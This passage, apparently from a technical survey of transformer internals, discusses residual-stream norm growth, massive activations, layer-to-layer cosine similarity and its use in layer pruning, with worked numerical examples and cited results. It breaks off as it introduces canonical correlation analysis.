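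Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, examined 16 models from nine families and found that the gains in the normalisation step before the feed-forward part get larger with depth. In Llama-2-7B, about 99% of the coordinates follow one shared upward path. They interpret the gains as a learned code that marks each layer's position. The gains alone are weak evidence for this, because multiplying them by 10 and dividing the weights applied to the result by 10 would not change the output. Their training experiments, described below, are stronger evidence that growth can be useful.

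### Updates relative to the stream

A layer's influence on the next layer's input depends on the size of its update compared with the stream it joins. The update-to-stream ratio is:

rₗ = ‖aₗ + mₗ‖ / ‖hₗ₋₁‖

In the toy model from the first section, a layer adds (5, 2), which has length 5.39, to the stream (3, 4), which has length 5. The ratio of the first length to the second is 1.08. In a copy of the model where both vectors are ten times as long, the lengths are 53.9 and 50, and the ratio is still 1.08.

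The ratio and the norm profile constrain each other only loosely. If a layer lengthens the stream by 4.5%, its ratio is 0.045, the minimum possible, when the update points exactly along the stream, and √(1.045² − 1), or about 0.30, when the update is at right angles to it. In GPT-2 XL, the attention and feed-forward outputs are too short to produce the observed growth if they are at right angles to the stream, so they must point partly along it.

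A layer can also make a large update without changing the vector's length. Changing (3, 4) to (4, 3) takes an update of length 1.41, which is 0.28 times the vector's length, yet that length stays at 5. A flat stretch in a norm profile is therefore no evidence that the layers there do little.

### Profiles of different models

Kumar and colleagues measured the residual stream at five matched depths in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B, always at the equals sign of an arithmetic problem. At every depth, the vectors in GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times as long as those in Llama, but this gap depends on the arbitrary scale of each model's stream. Between the first and last depths, the vectors grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama, and these ratios do not depend on scale. The average growth per layer was 5.8%, 5.6% and 9.5%, respectively.

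Gupta and colleagues, who plotted raw lengths for a million Wikipedia tokens, describe the growth as extreme in GPT-J and Pythia. Both results can be true, even though they seem opposite, because a vector can gain more length than another while growing by a smaller factor. A vector that goes from 100 to 310 gains 210 units and grows by a factor of 3.1, while one that goes from 5 to 44 gains only 39 units but grows by a factor of 8.8. The two studies also used different texts and tokens, so neither is a close check on the other.

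Steeper growth did not consistently go with better arithmetic. Llama's stream grew steeply and it answered 99.6% of the addition problems correctly, but Pythia's stream grew slightly more than GPT-J's and Pythia answered 77.2% correctly, against 84.2% for GPT-J. The three models also differ in their training data, their normalisation and whether their attention and feed-forward parts run in sequence or in parallel, which could also affect their accuracy.

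Vector length follows yet another pattern across the layers of the Qwen3 models. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied versions with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as the models reasoned through questions step by step. The average length over the response tokens was low and fairly steady for about three quarters of the layers, then rose sharply.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the late rise as a sign of reasoning. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features of which only a few are active at once, and picked out the features most active during step-by-step answers. Across layers, the activity of these features tracked vector length closely, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 in three Qwen3 models and Llama 3 8B. Some of that agreement comes from the method, because an autoencoder has to rebuild the whole hidden state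 from its features, so a longer vector needs larger feature values. According to a lemma in the paper, the squared length roughly equals the sum of the squared feature values.

At the same layer, hidden states had larger norms in step-by-step responses than in direct answers, and the gap widened in later layers. Because this comparison is between two kinds of text within one model, it doesn't show that a model generation whose norms rise more steeply in later layers does more reasoning.

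### Massive activations

The profiles above describe ordinary tokens. A few tokens, usually including the first, follow a different curve because they carry massive activations. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) puts these values at 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size in their layer.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how the values arise and disappear. In Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward part of the second layer writes them to the stream, and the feed-forward part of layer 31 removes them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. The layers in between add much smaller amounts to the same coordinates, typically by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The length of the affected token's vector therefore jumps early, stays roughly constant and drops near the end.

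The jump comes from a multiplication. The feed-forward part computes two sets of numbers from its input and multiplies them together. For the affected coordinates, the output is approximately:

λ (s · x)²

Here x is the normalised input, s is a fixed direction of length 1 and λ is a very large constant. With 4,096 coordinates, x has length 64. If x points exactly along s, (s · x)² is 4,096, whereas for a random x it averages 1. Only inputs close to the trigger direction s produce a massive activation.

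The first token nearly always comes close to s. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention applies the same fixed matrix to it in every prompt, and this matrix turns it towards s. When Sun and colleagues tried every vocabulary item in first position, 99.65% produced massive activations in Llama-2-7B, 99.77% in Llama 3 8B and 99.93% in Qwen3-8B. Full stops and line breaks can set off the same process later in a text. Because the first token's state is so similar from prompt to prompt, unlike that of ordinary content, a late layer's weights can store the right amount to subtract.

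The value persists between the jump and the drop because each layer adds its output to the stream instead of replacing what is there. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that in networks without residual connections, large values still appear in early layers but mostly do not persist into later ones.

#### Differences between models

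The starting layer varies. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places it at layer 2 in Mistral 7B, layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. Sun and colleagues found the same layer for Qwen3-8B, but *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) places it at layer 2 in Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 and 3.1 are separate releases, but the inputs may also have differed, since Oh and colleagues always began with the special token that marks the start of a text. The four-layer gap is not worth interpreting until someone runs both models on the same input.

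Shi and colleagues also report that the affected token's length keeps increasing after the starting layer in Llama 3.1 and Mistral but peaks at that layer in Qwen3. They seem to describe vectors after normalisation, whose lengths depend on the normalisation gains, so this is weak evidence about the residual stream.

The token that carries the massive activations also varies between models. In Mistral 7B, Oh and colleagues found that without the start token, the massive activations fell on the first full stop rather than the first word. Adding the start token at the beginning moved them to that token, and inserting it after the full stop produced them on both tokens. In Llama 2, they appear at the first position whatever the token. Because full stops and line breaks can also carry massive activations, dropping only the first token from an average may not remove their effect in either model.

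Models that have learned to use these values depend on them heavily. Oh and colleagues set to zero the weights behind the five largest intermediate values in Llama 3 8B, about 0.0005% of its parameters. Average accuracy on five tests fell from 73.0% to 39.4%. When they kept only those weights and set the rest of the two matrices that contain them to zero, accuracy was 71.0%.

### How one token distorts an average

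Take a prompt of 20 tokens. Nineteen are ordinary, and their length grows from 10 early in the model to 80 late in the model, a factor of 8. The first token has length 1,000 throughout because of one massive activation. (An ordinary vector of length 10 with 4,096 coordinates has a typical coordinate of about 0.16, so a value of 1,000 is some 6,400 times larger, within the range given above.)

Suppose the vectors of 19 ordinary tokens grow from length 10 at an early layer to 80 at a late one, while the vector of a twentieth token, which has a massive activation, stays at 1,000. The average length is (19 × 10 + 1,000) / 20 = 59.5 at the early layer and (19 × 80 + 1,000) / 20 = 126 at the late one, an increase of about 2.1 times. In a second model with the same ordinary tokens and no massive activation, the average would grow 8 times. Comparing the two averages would suggest a large difference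 between the models, even though 19 of the 20 tokens have vectors of the same length in both.

Averaging the squares of the lengths is worse, because it hides almost all the growth. The root-mean-square length rises only 6%, from about 224 to 237. The median correctly rises from 10 to 80.

Update-to-stream ratios have the same weakness if researchers average before dividing. Suppose a layer adds an update of length 10 to each of 20 tokens, where the first token has length 1,000 and the other 19 have length 50. The ratio is 0.01 for the first token and 0.2 for the others, so the mean ratio is 0.19. Dividing the average update by the average stream length instead gives 10 / 97.5, or 0.10.

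### Designs that change the profile

Whether a model has massive activations depends partly on design choices that have little effect on how well it predicts text. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, usually on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time. The table gives each model's largest activation and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

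| Change to the baseline | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm) | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Normalise each part's output as well | 520 | 9.8 |
| Normalise outputs, and inputs only for queries and keys | 92 | 10.0 |
| Gate each coordinate of the attention output | 202 | 10.0 |
| Gate each attention head as a whole | 186 | 10.1 |
| Train without weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Compute the loss only at positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 42,365 | 10.1 |

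The largest value is about 460 times the smallest, yet the two models have almost the same perplexity. Massive activations are therefore not necessary for a good model, even though Llama 3 8B fails without the weights that produce them.

#### Extra normalisation

Normalising each part's output limits how much that part can add to the stream. With gains of 1 and 4,096 coordinates, every update has length 64, however large the raw output was. A 32-layer model has 64 parts, so together their updates can add at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 to the stream's length, or 512 if they are at right angles to one another. Learned gains can raise these limits, but only by growing above 1.

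Google's Gemma 2 normalises both the input and the output of each part. The result in the table suggests that it has smaller massive activations than a pre-norm model trained the same way would have. This is only a prediction, because Gemma 2's training differs from that of the 7-billion-parameter test models in many other ways.

#### Gates

A gate multiplies the attention output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the token's hidden state. Kim, Shin and Park (2026) report in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* that such a gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% in earlier work. In their own training runs, the first token's vector came to dominate the others without the gate, but much less so with it. The gate has to depend on the current text. In the models Sun and colleagues trained, gates with fixed values left the largest activation at around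 1,800 to 1,900.

Qwen3-Next uses this kind of gate, so a fall in average length from Qwen3 to Qwen3-Next could come from the first token alone.

Gates can also follow the normalisation step. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) finds that this further reduces the outliers in the stream, even in models that already gate their attention, and lowers the loss. The reduction in outliers also held in a model with 24.6 billion parameters.

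#### Larger streams

Other designs make the residual stream larger. Srivastava and Kanan replace the separate gains of each layer with one shared list, which the model scales and rotates according to the layer number. They apply it to both the input and the output of each part. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, this gave the final residual stream 4 times the variance of an ordinary pre-norm model. Added to a model that also normalises outputs, it gave 94 times the variance. Gupta and colleagues found that the coordinates of a hidden state average close to zero in the seven models they studied. If that also holds here, variance is proportional to squared length, and the streams were about 2 and about 10 times as long.

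The pre-norm version reached the ordinary model's loss with an estimated 3.4 times less computation. This counts against the view that growth is a defect that weakens the effect of the later layers. But the comparison also included Layer-Norm Scaling, which shrinks the inputs of later layers and gave a stream with less than a third of the pre-norm variance. Average test accuracy was 48.0% for the pre-norm model, 50.9% for Layer-Norm Scaling, and 52.6% for the method with the larger stream. Both a smaller and a larger stream went with better results, so the size of the stream can't be what decides quality.

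With Attention Residuals, each layer reads a learned mixture of earlier outputs instead of their plain sum. Srivastava and Kanan describe this as a way to keep magnitudes bounded. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) nevertheless finds larger peak values across the model's depth than in an ordinary transformer. The two accounts are compatible because a few coordinates can be large even when overall growth is limited. The norms in such a model are not those of a running sum, so their growth rate is hard to compare with Llama's.

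### Comparing one generation with another

Rescaling a model can produce an equivalent copy whose vectors have different lengths, so "Llama 3 has longer vectors than Llama 2" would not be a finding about how either model works. Researchers can still compare the shapes of the norm profiles, because on a logarithmic axis a change of scale moves the whole curve up or down without bending it. They can slide one generation's curve onto another's and compare the remaining differences. Dividing each curve by its value at one early layer also removes the difference in scale, but then anything odd about that layer affects every other point.

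Ratios of magnitudes between layers are meaningful only when the vectors share one scale, as they do in the residual stream of a pre-norm model. The attention output before the projection has no shared scale, because each head in each layer can have its own. A rescaled copy of the model with the same outputs could therefore have any pattern of magnitudes across layers, which affects how to interpret the magnitudes in the Llama study. Original transformers, which normalise the stream after each addition, have a similar problem. Multiplying one normalisation step's gains by 10 and adjusting the next component's weights to compensate leaves the outputs unchanged, so the lengths at different depths are not in the same units.

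The size of the largest coordinate is also a poor basis for comparison, because a rotation can turn a single value of 1,000 into 4,096 values of about 16. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trace the concentration of large values in single coordinates to the optimiser in *From Attention to Activation*. They trained small GPT-2 models and measured kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed values and higher when a few values are extreme. It was 140 with the Adam optimiser and about 3 with plain stochastic gradient descent. Changing the optimiser between model generations could therefore change the size of the largest coordinate. A better measure is the length of the affected token's vector divided by the median length for ordinary tokens in the same layer, because rotation and rescaling don't change this ratio.

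Even with these measures, a comparison needs the same texts, the same start token and separate curves for ordinary and affected tokens. If the profiles of two generations still differ, the models are not rotated or rescaled copies of each other, but they may still reach their answers in the same way. When Sun and colleagues doubled the training of their baseline model from 100 to 200 billion tokens, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848 with no change in design. Meta trained Llama 3 on several times as many tokens as Llama 2, so longer training alone could account for part of any difference in their massive activations.

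## Cosine similarity between layers of one model

Cosine similarity measures how closely two hidden states point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. Directions are hard to compare between separately trained models because their coordinates don't match, but the layers of one model share the coordinates of the residual stream, so the cosine between their hidden states is meaningful. For neighbouring layers it is usually close to 1. Many researchers have concluded that such layers do little, and some have deleted them to make models smaller. Whether they are right depends on what the cosine would be if every layer contributed equally, and on how removing a layer affects the model.

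### Three different cosines

Papers use "cosine similarity" for at least three quantities. In the table, uₗ is the update from layer l. The last column uses the toy model from the first section, whose layer moves a token from (3, 4) to (8, 6). It also uses a second token, which ends up at (8, −6).

| Quantity | Formula | Vectors compared | Toy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent-layer cosine | cos(hₗ₋₁, hₗ) | One token's hidden states before and after a layer | 0.96 |
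| Update-to-stream cosine | cos(uₗ, hₗ₋₁) | A layer's update and the hidden state it joins | 0.85 |
| Between-input cosine | cos(hₗ, h′ₗ) | Hidden states of two inputs after the same layer | 0.28 |

For a single token, the adjacent-layer cosine follows from the update-to-stream cosine c and the update-to-stream ratio r:

cos(hₗ₋₁, hₗ) = (1 + rc) / √(1 + 2rc + r²)

Suppose a layer's update is a fifth as long as the stream, so r is 0.2. The adjacent-layer cosine is 0.982 if the update points partly against the stream (c = −0.5), 0.981 if it is at right angles to the stream (c = 0), and 0.988 if it points partly along the stream (c = 0.5). These three updates change the hidden state in quite different ways, yet their cosines are almost the same. No update of this length can bring the cosine below √(1 − 0.2²), or about 0.980. A negative cosine is possible only if the update is longer than the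 stream.

### Why neighbouring hidden states are similar

The residual stream is a running sum, and a sum of many terms changes little when one more term is added. To put a number on this, take the previous section's example of right-angled updates of length 1, and ignore the embedding. After l layers, the squared length of the stream is l. The next update is at right angles to hₗ, so the dot product of hₗ and hₗ₊₁ is just the squared length of hₗ, which gives:

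cos(hₗ, hₗ₊₁) = l / (√l × √(l + 1)) = √(l / (l + 1))

The cosine similarity is 0.707 at l = 1, 0.953 at l = 10 and 0.984 at l = 30. Every layer in this example contributes the same amount to the final hidden state, so the later layers have higher cosines only because of their position.

Appendix A of *ShortGPT* derives the same square root for pre-norm models with random starting weights, where updates stay about the same size while the stream grows with the square root of depth. *ShortGPT* takes this as a reason to expect deep layers to do little. But the result holds for a network that has learned nothing, so a high cosine similarity in a trained model may reflect the architecture more than what the layer has learned.

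In trained models, updates can grow from layer to layer. In GPT-2 XL, as the previous section described, the residual stream lengthens by about 4.5% per layer. If each update were at right angles to the stream, the cosine between adjacent layers would be the old length divided by the new one, 1/1.045 or about 0.957, at every layer. GPT-2 XL's updates point partly along the stream, so the actual cosine should be somewhat higher.

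Some published thresholds look weak against these baselines. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* labels layers idle when their cosine similarity is above 0.95. If all layers' updates were equal in size and at right angles to each other, every layer from about the tenth onwards would exceed this threshold.

Norm growth also affects comparisons between models. At the average growth rates from the previous section, 5.6% per layer in Pythia and 9.5% in Llama 3.1 8B, adjacent-layer cosines would be 0.947 and 0.913 if each update were at right angles to its layer's input. A gap of about 0.03 between the two models would therefore give no information beyond their norm profiles.

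Neighbouring layers can be very similar even when distant layers are not. In the example with equal updates, the cosine between layers 5 and 30 is √(5/30), or 0.41. *OrthoRank* reports the same pattern for ordinary tokens in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, where the cosine is high between neighbouring layers but low between the last layer and the layer just after the sink forms.

In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) tested whether cosine similarity misses similarities between layers because it is sensitive to rotation. They trained a small vision transformer on two image collections and compared each layer with the final layer, using both the average cosine and CKA, which ignores rotation. The two measures gave similar curves, which suggests that the layers do not rotate the representation much relative to one another. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the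 residual connections. They subtracted the average vector from the hidden states before comparing them, so the two measures may not agree for raw vectors that share a large common component.

### What the updates show

Csordás and colleagues measured the update-to-stream cosine in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school-level maths problems from the GSM8K test, and found that it changes sign around the middle of the model. The cosine is near zero in the first layer, which they interpret as the layer writing something new. After a short, mostly positive stretch, it is negative for the rest of the first half and positive in the second half. They interpret the negative values as layers mostly erasing what is already in the stream, and the positive values as layers strengthening it. The update-to-stream ratio drops near the sign change, most sharply for attention. They found a similar division between the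 two halves of Qwen 3.

A layer can also erase and write at the same time, and Csordás and colleagues warn that the new content then doesn't show up in the cosine. Suppose the residual stream is (10, 0) and the layer's update is (−1, 3). Their cosine is −0.32, which suggests erasure, although the layer wrote three times as much as it removed. Csordás and colleagues also note that models probably store many features in overlapping directions, so an update that strengthens one feature may look like a change to another.

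Splitting the update into two parts avoids some of this ambiguity. *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (2026) separates a parallel part, which only rescales the incoming state, from an orthogonal part, which turns it. In the toy model, the update (5, 2) has a parallel part of (2.76, 3.68), which makes the stream 1.92 times as long, and an orthogonal part of (2.24, −1.68). RMSNorm removes this rescaling from the next layer's input, but the rescaling still affects later layers because an update of a given size turns a longer stream less. The paper tracks the ratio of the two parts while two Qwen3 models generate text.

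*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares updates with each other, taking the cosine between those of two consecutive layers in a Llama model with 4,096 coordinates. As a chance baseline, it pairs one token's update with a different token's update at the next layer. These mismatched pairs have an average cosine of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033. The spread is about twice what random directions would give, because the updates of any one layer are concentrated in roughly 500 to 800 dimensions. The paper counts a layer as correcting the previous one when the cosine for the same token is below −0.1, about three standard deviations from the mean, and most of the corrections it finds lie between −0.15 and −0.25. So a layer often partly undoes the previous layer's update. The adjacent-layer cosine would barely show this, since it could be 0.98 at both layers.

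#### Effective depth in base, instruct and reasoning models

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, used the sign change to define a model's effective depth as the layer where the update-to-stream cosine goes from negative to positive. They averaged the cosine over whole layers and their attention and feed-forward parts. (A later section covers a different effective-depth score, built on CKA.) They compared Qwen2.5 models of four sizes with their instruction-tuned versions and with versions trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They tested the models on HellaSwag (which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage), GSM8K, and problems from AIME, a much harder high-school maths contest.

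They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to an earlier hidden state to see what the model would predict at that point. This gave two more definitions of effective depth. One is the layer where the divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum. The other is the first layer whose five most likely tokens overlap with the final five by more than 30%. The table gives the results for the 32-billion-parameter models, which have 64 layers.

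| Model | Sign change, HellaSwag | Sign change, GSM8K | Sign change, AIME | Half divergence, GSM8K | Top-five overlap, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 43 | 46 | 46 | 57 | 59 |
| Instruct | 43 | 46 | 43 | 58 | 60 |
| Reasoning | 42 | 42 | 46 | 55 | 58 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models don't use more of their depth for each token, and that models don't use more of it on harder problems. They attribute the better performance of reasoning models to their ability to work over longer stretches of text. The table fits that conclusion, but the measure is coarse. The cosine similarity for Qwen2.5-Math-7B changes sign at layer 11 on GSM8K and at layer 16 on both other tests. For the smallest reasoning model, the half-divergence layer is 20 on HellaSwag, 1 on GSM8K and 24 on AIME. Hu and colleagues acknowledge some instability in their metrics, so a gap of three or four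 layers between two models is not worth interpreting.

The definitions also differ in how many layers they place after the effective depth. For the base model on GSM8K, the sign change places about a quarter of the layers there, while the top-five overlap places about 6%. The layers after the sign change are "ineffective" only by that definition, since the model's prediction still changes a good deal there.

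### Similarity between different inputs

The between-input cosine describes how spread out the hidden states are at one layer, not how much a layer changes them. To explain why hidden states move apart with depth, Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, measured this cosine for the last-token hidden states of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The average was about 0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and about 0.8 in Pythia 6.9B. Because it changed little from layer to layer in all three models, the growing length of the hidden-state vectors was the better explanation.

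Viswanathan and colleagues had earlier found that cosine similarity rises with depth in Llama. They compared tokens within the same prompt, whereas Schulte and Rügamer compared the last tokens of different prompts. Tokens in one prompt draw on the same earlier tokens through attention, so we expect them to become more alike. The two results don't conflict, although a summary could describe both as "cosine similarity across the layers of Llama".

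*OrthoRank* finds that ordinary tokens gradually turn towards the sink token, which is another possible reason for the rise. The effect is probably small. The sink's hidden state is nearly the same in every prompt, so a strong turn towards it would also make different prompts more similar, and Schulte and Rügamer did not find such an increase in Mistral.

A large shared component can produce a between-input cosine of 0.8, as in the discussion of unlearning, so this value doesn't show that Pythia barely distinguishes between inputs. If the individual parts are at right angles to one another and to the shared vector, the cosine is 0.8 when the shared vector is twice as long as each individual part and 0.2 when it is half as long. Subtracting the shared vector reduces both figures to 0, and the individual parts may be just as informative in one model as in the other.

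Pythia also uses full layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Adding the same large number to every coordinate of every embedding therefore produces a model with the same outputs, but its between-input cosine can be close to 1. Such a shift is unlikely to explain the 0.8, since Gupta and colleagues found that the coordinates of hidden states average close to zero.

### The argument for removing layers

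Two papers from 2024 turned the adjacent-layer cosine into a test of which layers a model needs. *ShortGPT* defines a layer's Block Influence as 1 minus its average adjacent-layer cosine, and removes the layers with the lowest scores. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used the angular distance:

d = arccos(cosine) / π

A cosine of 0.984 corresponds to an angle of 10.3 degrees and an angular distance of 0.057. Gromov and colleagues measured the distance between the state entering layer l and the state entering layer l + n, then deleted the run of n layers with the smallest distance. They usually "healed" the model afterward with a small amount of further training.

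Gromov and colleagues reasoned that if a layer's update is small compared with the residual stream it is added to, removing the layer leaves the next layer's input almost unchanged, so that layer's output should also be almost unchanged. They recognised that errors could cascade through the layers that follow, so they expected deep layers to be safer to remove than early ones.

After healing, Llama-2-70B kept most of its accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with up to about half of its layers removed. The limit was about 35% for Mistral 7B and about 20% for the Qwen models. *ShortGPT* removed 27.1% of Llama-2-7B without healing, and the MMLU score fell only from 45.4 to 44.0.

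However, the same removal cut Llama-2-7B's score on XSum, a summarisation test, from 19.4 to 0.67. In a compressed version of the model, deleting nine of the 32 layers left the MMLU score at about 43 but raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8. Gromov and colleagues found that any removal hurt performance on GSM8K and HellaSwag. A model can evidently keep its multiple-choice score while losing its ability to write, so a finding that a layer matters little may apply only to answering exam questions.

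The last layer is also an exception to the square-root formula, which predicts that this layer should matter least. Removing it from Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Removing only its feed-forward part raised perplexity to 12.4, while removing only its attention part raised it to 7.65. *ShortGPT* suggests that this feed-forward part works as an extension of the final output matrix.

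Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, provide the best later support for using the cosine. They replaced each run of eight consecutive layers in Llama 3 8B with a linear map, one run at a time, and measured accuracy. Accuracy was highest when they replaced the run with the highest cosine between the hidden states before and after it. Choosing the run by ordinary distance between the vectors worked badly, probably because hidden states are short in the early layers, so even a large change of direction there covers a small distance.

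Studies differ on how much removing layers lowers test scores. *ShortGPT* reports a loss of 3.0 points on seven tests after removing a fifth of Llama 13B. *GatePrune* (2025) reports losses of 9.2 to 11.2 points after using the same criterion to remove eight of 40 layers from a Llama model of the same size. Removing four layers lowered scores by 1.7 to 3.9 points and made the model only 1.10 times as fast. The choice of tests may explain part of the gap between the studies.

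### The case against the argument

In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) proved that a layer can be essential even when its cosine similarity is close to 1. For any set of labelled texts, it is possible to build a transformer that classifies every text correctly but gets every one wrong without its highest-cosine layer, however close to 1 that layer's cosine is required to be.

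Their construction requires that later layers amplify the small change that the crucial layer makes, and that some coordinates have no effect on the answer, so that other layers can make large changes there. In a simplified version with three coordinates, the model chooses class A if the final state's first coordinate is larger than its second, and class B otherwise. The correct answer is A.

1. The embedding is (0, 1, 0). Layer 1 adds 10 to the third coordinate, giving (0, 1, 10), with an adjacent-layer cosine of 0.10.
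2. Layer 2 adds 1 to the first coordinate, giving (1, 1, 10), with a cosine of 0.995.
3. Layer 3 adds ten times the first coordinate to itself and clears the third, giving (11, 1, 0), with a cosine of 0.11.

The model correctly outputs A. Without layer 2, which has the highest cosine, the first coordinate stays at 0, layer 3 has nothing to amplify, and the final state is (0, 1, 0), so the model outputs B. The example leaves out normalisation, but Hinostroza and colleagues explain how to set its parameters so that the construction still works.

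The proof shows that such a model can exist, but not how common the problem is in trained models. To find out, the team removed layers one at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) and measured the change in accuracy on ten datasets. They left out the first two and last two layers, which clearly matter, leaving 28 layers per model to compare.

In the most striking case, removing OLMo's layer 16 reduced accuracy by an average of 66% and left the model at chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, even though the layer's high cosine suggests that it does little. The paper attributes this to later layers amplifying a small change, as in the proof.

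Across all layers and datasets, the correlation between 1 minus the cosine and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. These negative correlations mean that removing layers that rotated the state more tended to reduce accuracy more, consistent with the pruning argument. But the cosine accounts for only about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in the accuracy change, respectively (the squared correlations).

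The team also ranked the layers from least to most relevant by each measure, and the cosine gave the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. That figure overstates the problem because it counts any miss, even by one place, and a random ranking of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time. Where removing several layers makes almost no difference to accuracy, their true order is partly noise, so even a good measure would often miss the exact rank. The rate of substantial errors, 53.6%, is more useful.

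A single score per layer also hides differences between tasks. The cosines were much the same for every dataset, but the effect of removing a layer varied. Removing OLMo's layer 14 lowered its accuracy by about 41% on a maths dataset and about 1% on a coding dataset. Removing Mistral's layer 23 raised its maths accuracy by about 25% and lowered its coding accuracy by about 6%. Choosing which layers to remove by accuracy instead of cosine let Llama 3 8B lose 22% of its layers and still score above 75% on HellaSwag, which weakens Gromov and colleagues' conclusion that the test needs every layer.

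### How far the cosine can be trusted

Cosine similarity is a quick and reasonably effective way to choose which parts of a model to remove. Hinostroza and colleagues used several criteria to remove a quarter of Llama 3 8B, without further training afterward (known as healing), and averaged the results over eight tests. The full model scored 70.0. Selecting by cosine gave 60.1, better than selecting by perplexity (47.1) or by the similarity of the models' outputs (56.2). Selecting by accuracy gave 65.0 with a mix of data from all eight tests, but only 50.2 with general web text. The cosine took about nine minutes to compute, while the accuracy method took 4.6 hours on average.

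Results after healing are much weaker evidence that the cosine is a good way to choose which layers to remove. With a quarter of the layers gone, healed models performed about equally well whichever criterion had selected the layers, and even random removal was competitive. The choice of criterion made a clear difference only at 50% removal, where the models kept 42.2% of the original's above-chance performance when the layers were selected by accuracy, 31.2% when selected by cosine and 20.5% when selected at random.

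The positive result from *ReplaceMe* and the weak correlations from Hinostroza and colleagues are compatible. *ReplaceMe* compared runs of eight layers across the whole model, including early runs that no model can do without. Hinostroza and colleagues compared single layers in the middle, where cosines vary less. The cosine seems to identify a broad region where layers can be removed with little damage, but it is poor at identifying which layers within that region matter.

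Even the broad region may differ in kind between models. *StructLens* (2026) compares cosine similarity, CKA and several structural scores as guides to pruning. It finds that the best measure is consistent within a model family, but this gives no reason to expect one measure to suit all families.

Combining the cosine with the size of the update, as *SimDiff* (2026) does, can catch layers that lengthen the residual stream vector without changing its direction, but it doesn't solve the problem the theorem identifies. In the three-coordinate example, layer 2 also has the smallest update, with length 1 compared with 10 and about 14 for the others. Both measures describe only the change a layer makes, and the importance of that change depends on what the later layers do with it.

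Csordás and colleagues tested that dependence in Llama 3.1 70B by skipping one layer at a time and measuring the effects. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the later layers' updates much less than skipping one in the first half, and it barely affected later tokens. But the second-half layers were about as important as the first-half layers for predicting the current token.

Removal tests also have limits, because they send the remaining layers inputs unlike those they received in training. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing one layer can make another more or less important. In the *ReplaceMe* experiments, deleting a quarter of Llama 3 8B's layers raised its perplexity from 3.1 to 2,217. Replacing the deleted layers with a single linear map lowered it to 21, and a map that only rescaled each coordinate lowered it to 89. The deleted layers clearly contributed to the model's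 predictions, but much of the damage from removing them came from sending later layers vectors on the wrong scale.

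## Similarity measures for models with different coordinates

Separately trained models don't share coordinates, so comparing their hidden states requires a measure that gives a perfect score to a model and a copy that differs only in its coordinates. Most such measures compare how each model arranges a whole set of texts, for example which ones lie close together, instead of directly comparing each text's vectors in the two models. Neuroscientists have long worked this way, because a cell in one brain has no known counterpart in another. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* illustrates the idea with the urban layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, which a geographer can compare even though São Paulo is far larger.

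Suppose a model represents each of three texts with two coordinates, and X is the matrix of these representations. A second model's matrix, Y, is X rotated by 90 degrees, and a third model's matrix, Z, is X with the second coordinate multiplied by 3.

| Text | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −3) |

The cosine between a text's vectors in X and Y is 0 for all three texts. But the distances between texts are the same in both models, at 1.41 between texts 1 and 2 and 2.24 for the other two pairs. A useful measure should therefore treat X and Y as identical. Researchers disagree about whether it should also treat Z as identical to X. Z holds the same information as X but gives more weight to one part of it.

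Each of the three matrices is centred by subtracting its average row from every row, so that each column averages to zero. Most of the measures below need this. Centring also removes the large shared component that can push the cosine between any two hidden states towards 1.

### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, looks for quantities that both models hold. It takes a weighted sum of the coordinates in each model, which gives one number per text on each side. It picks the weights that make the two lists of numbers correlate as strongly as possible:

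ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv)

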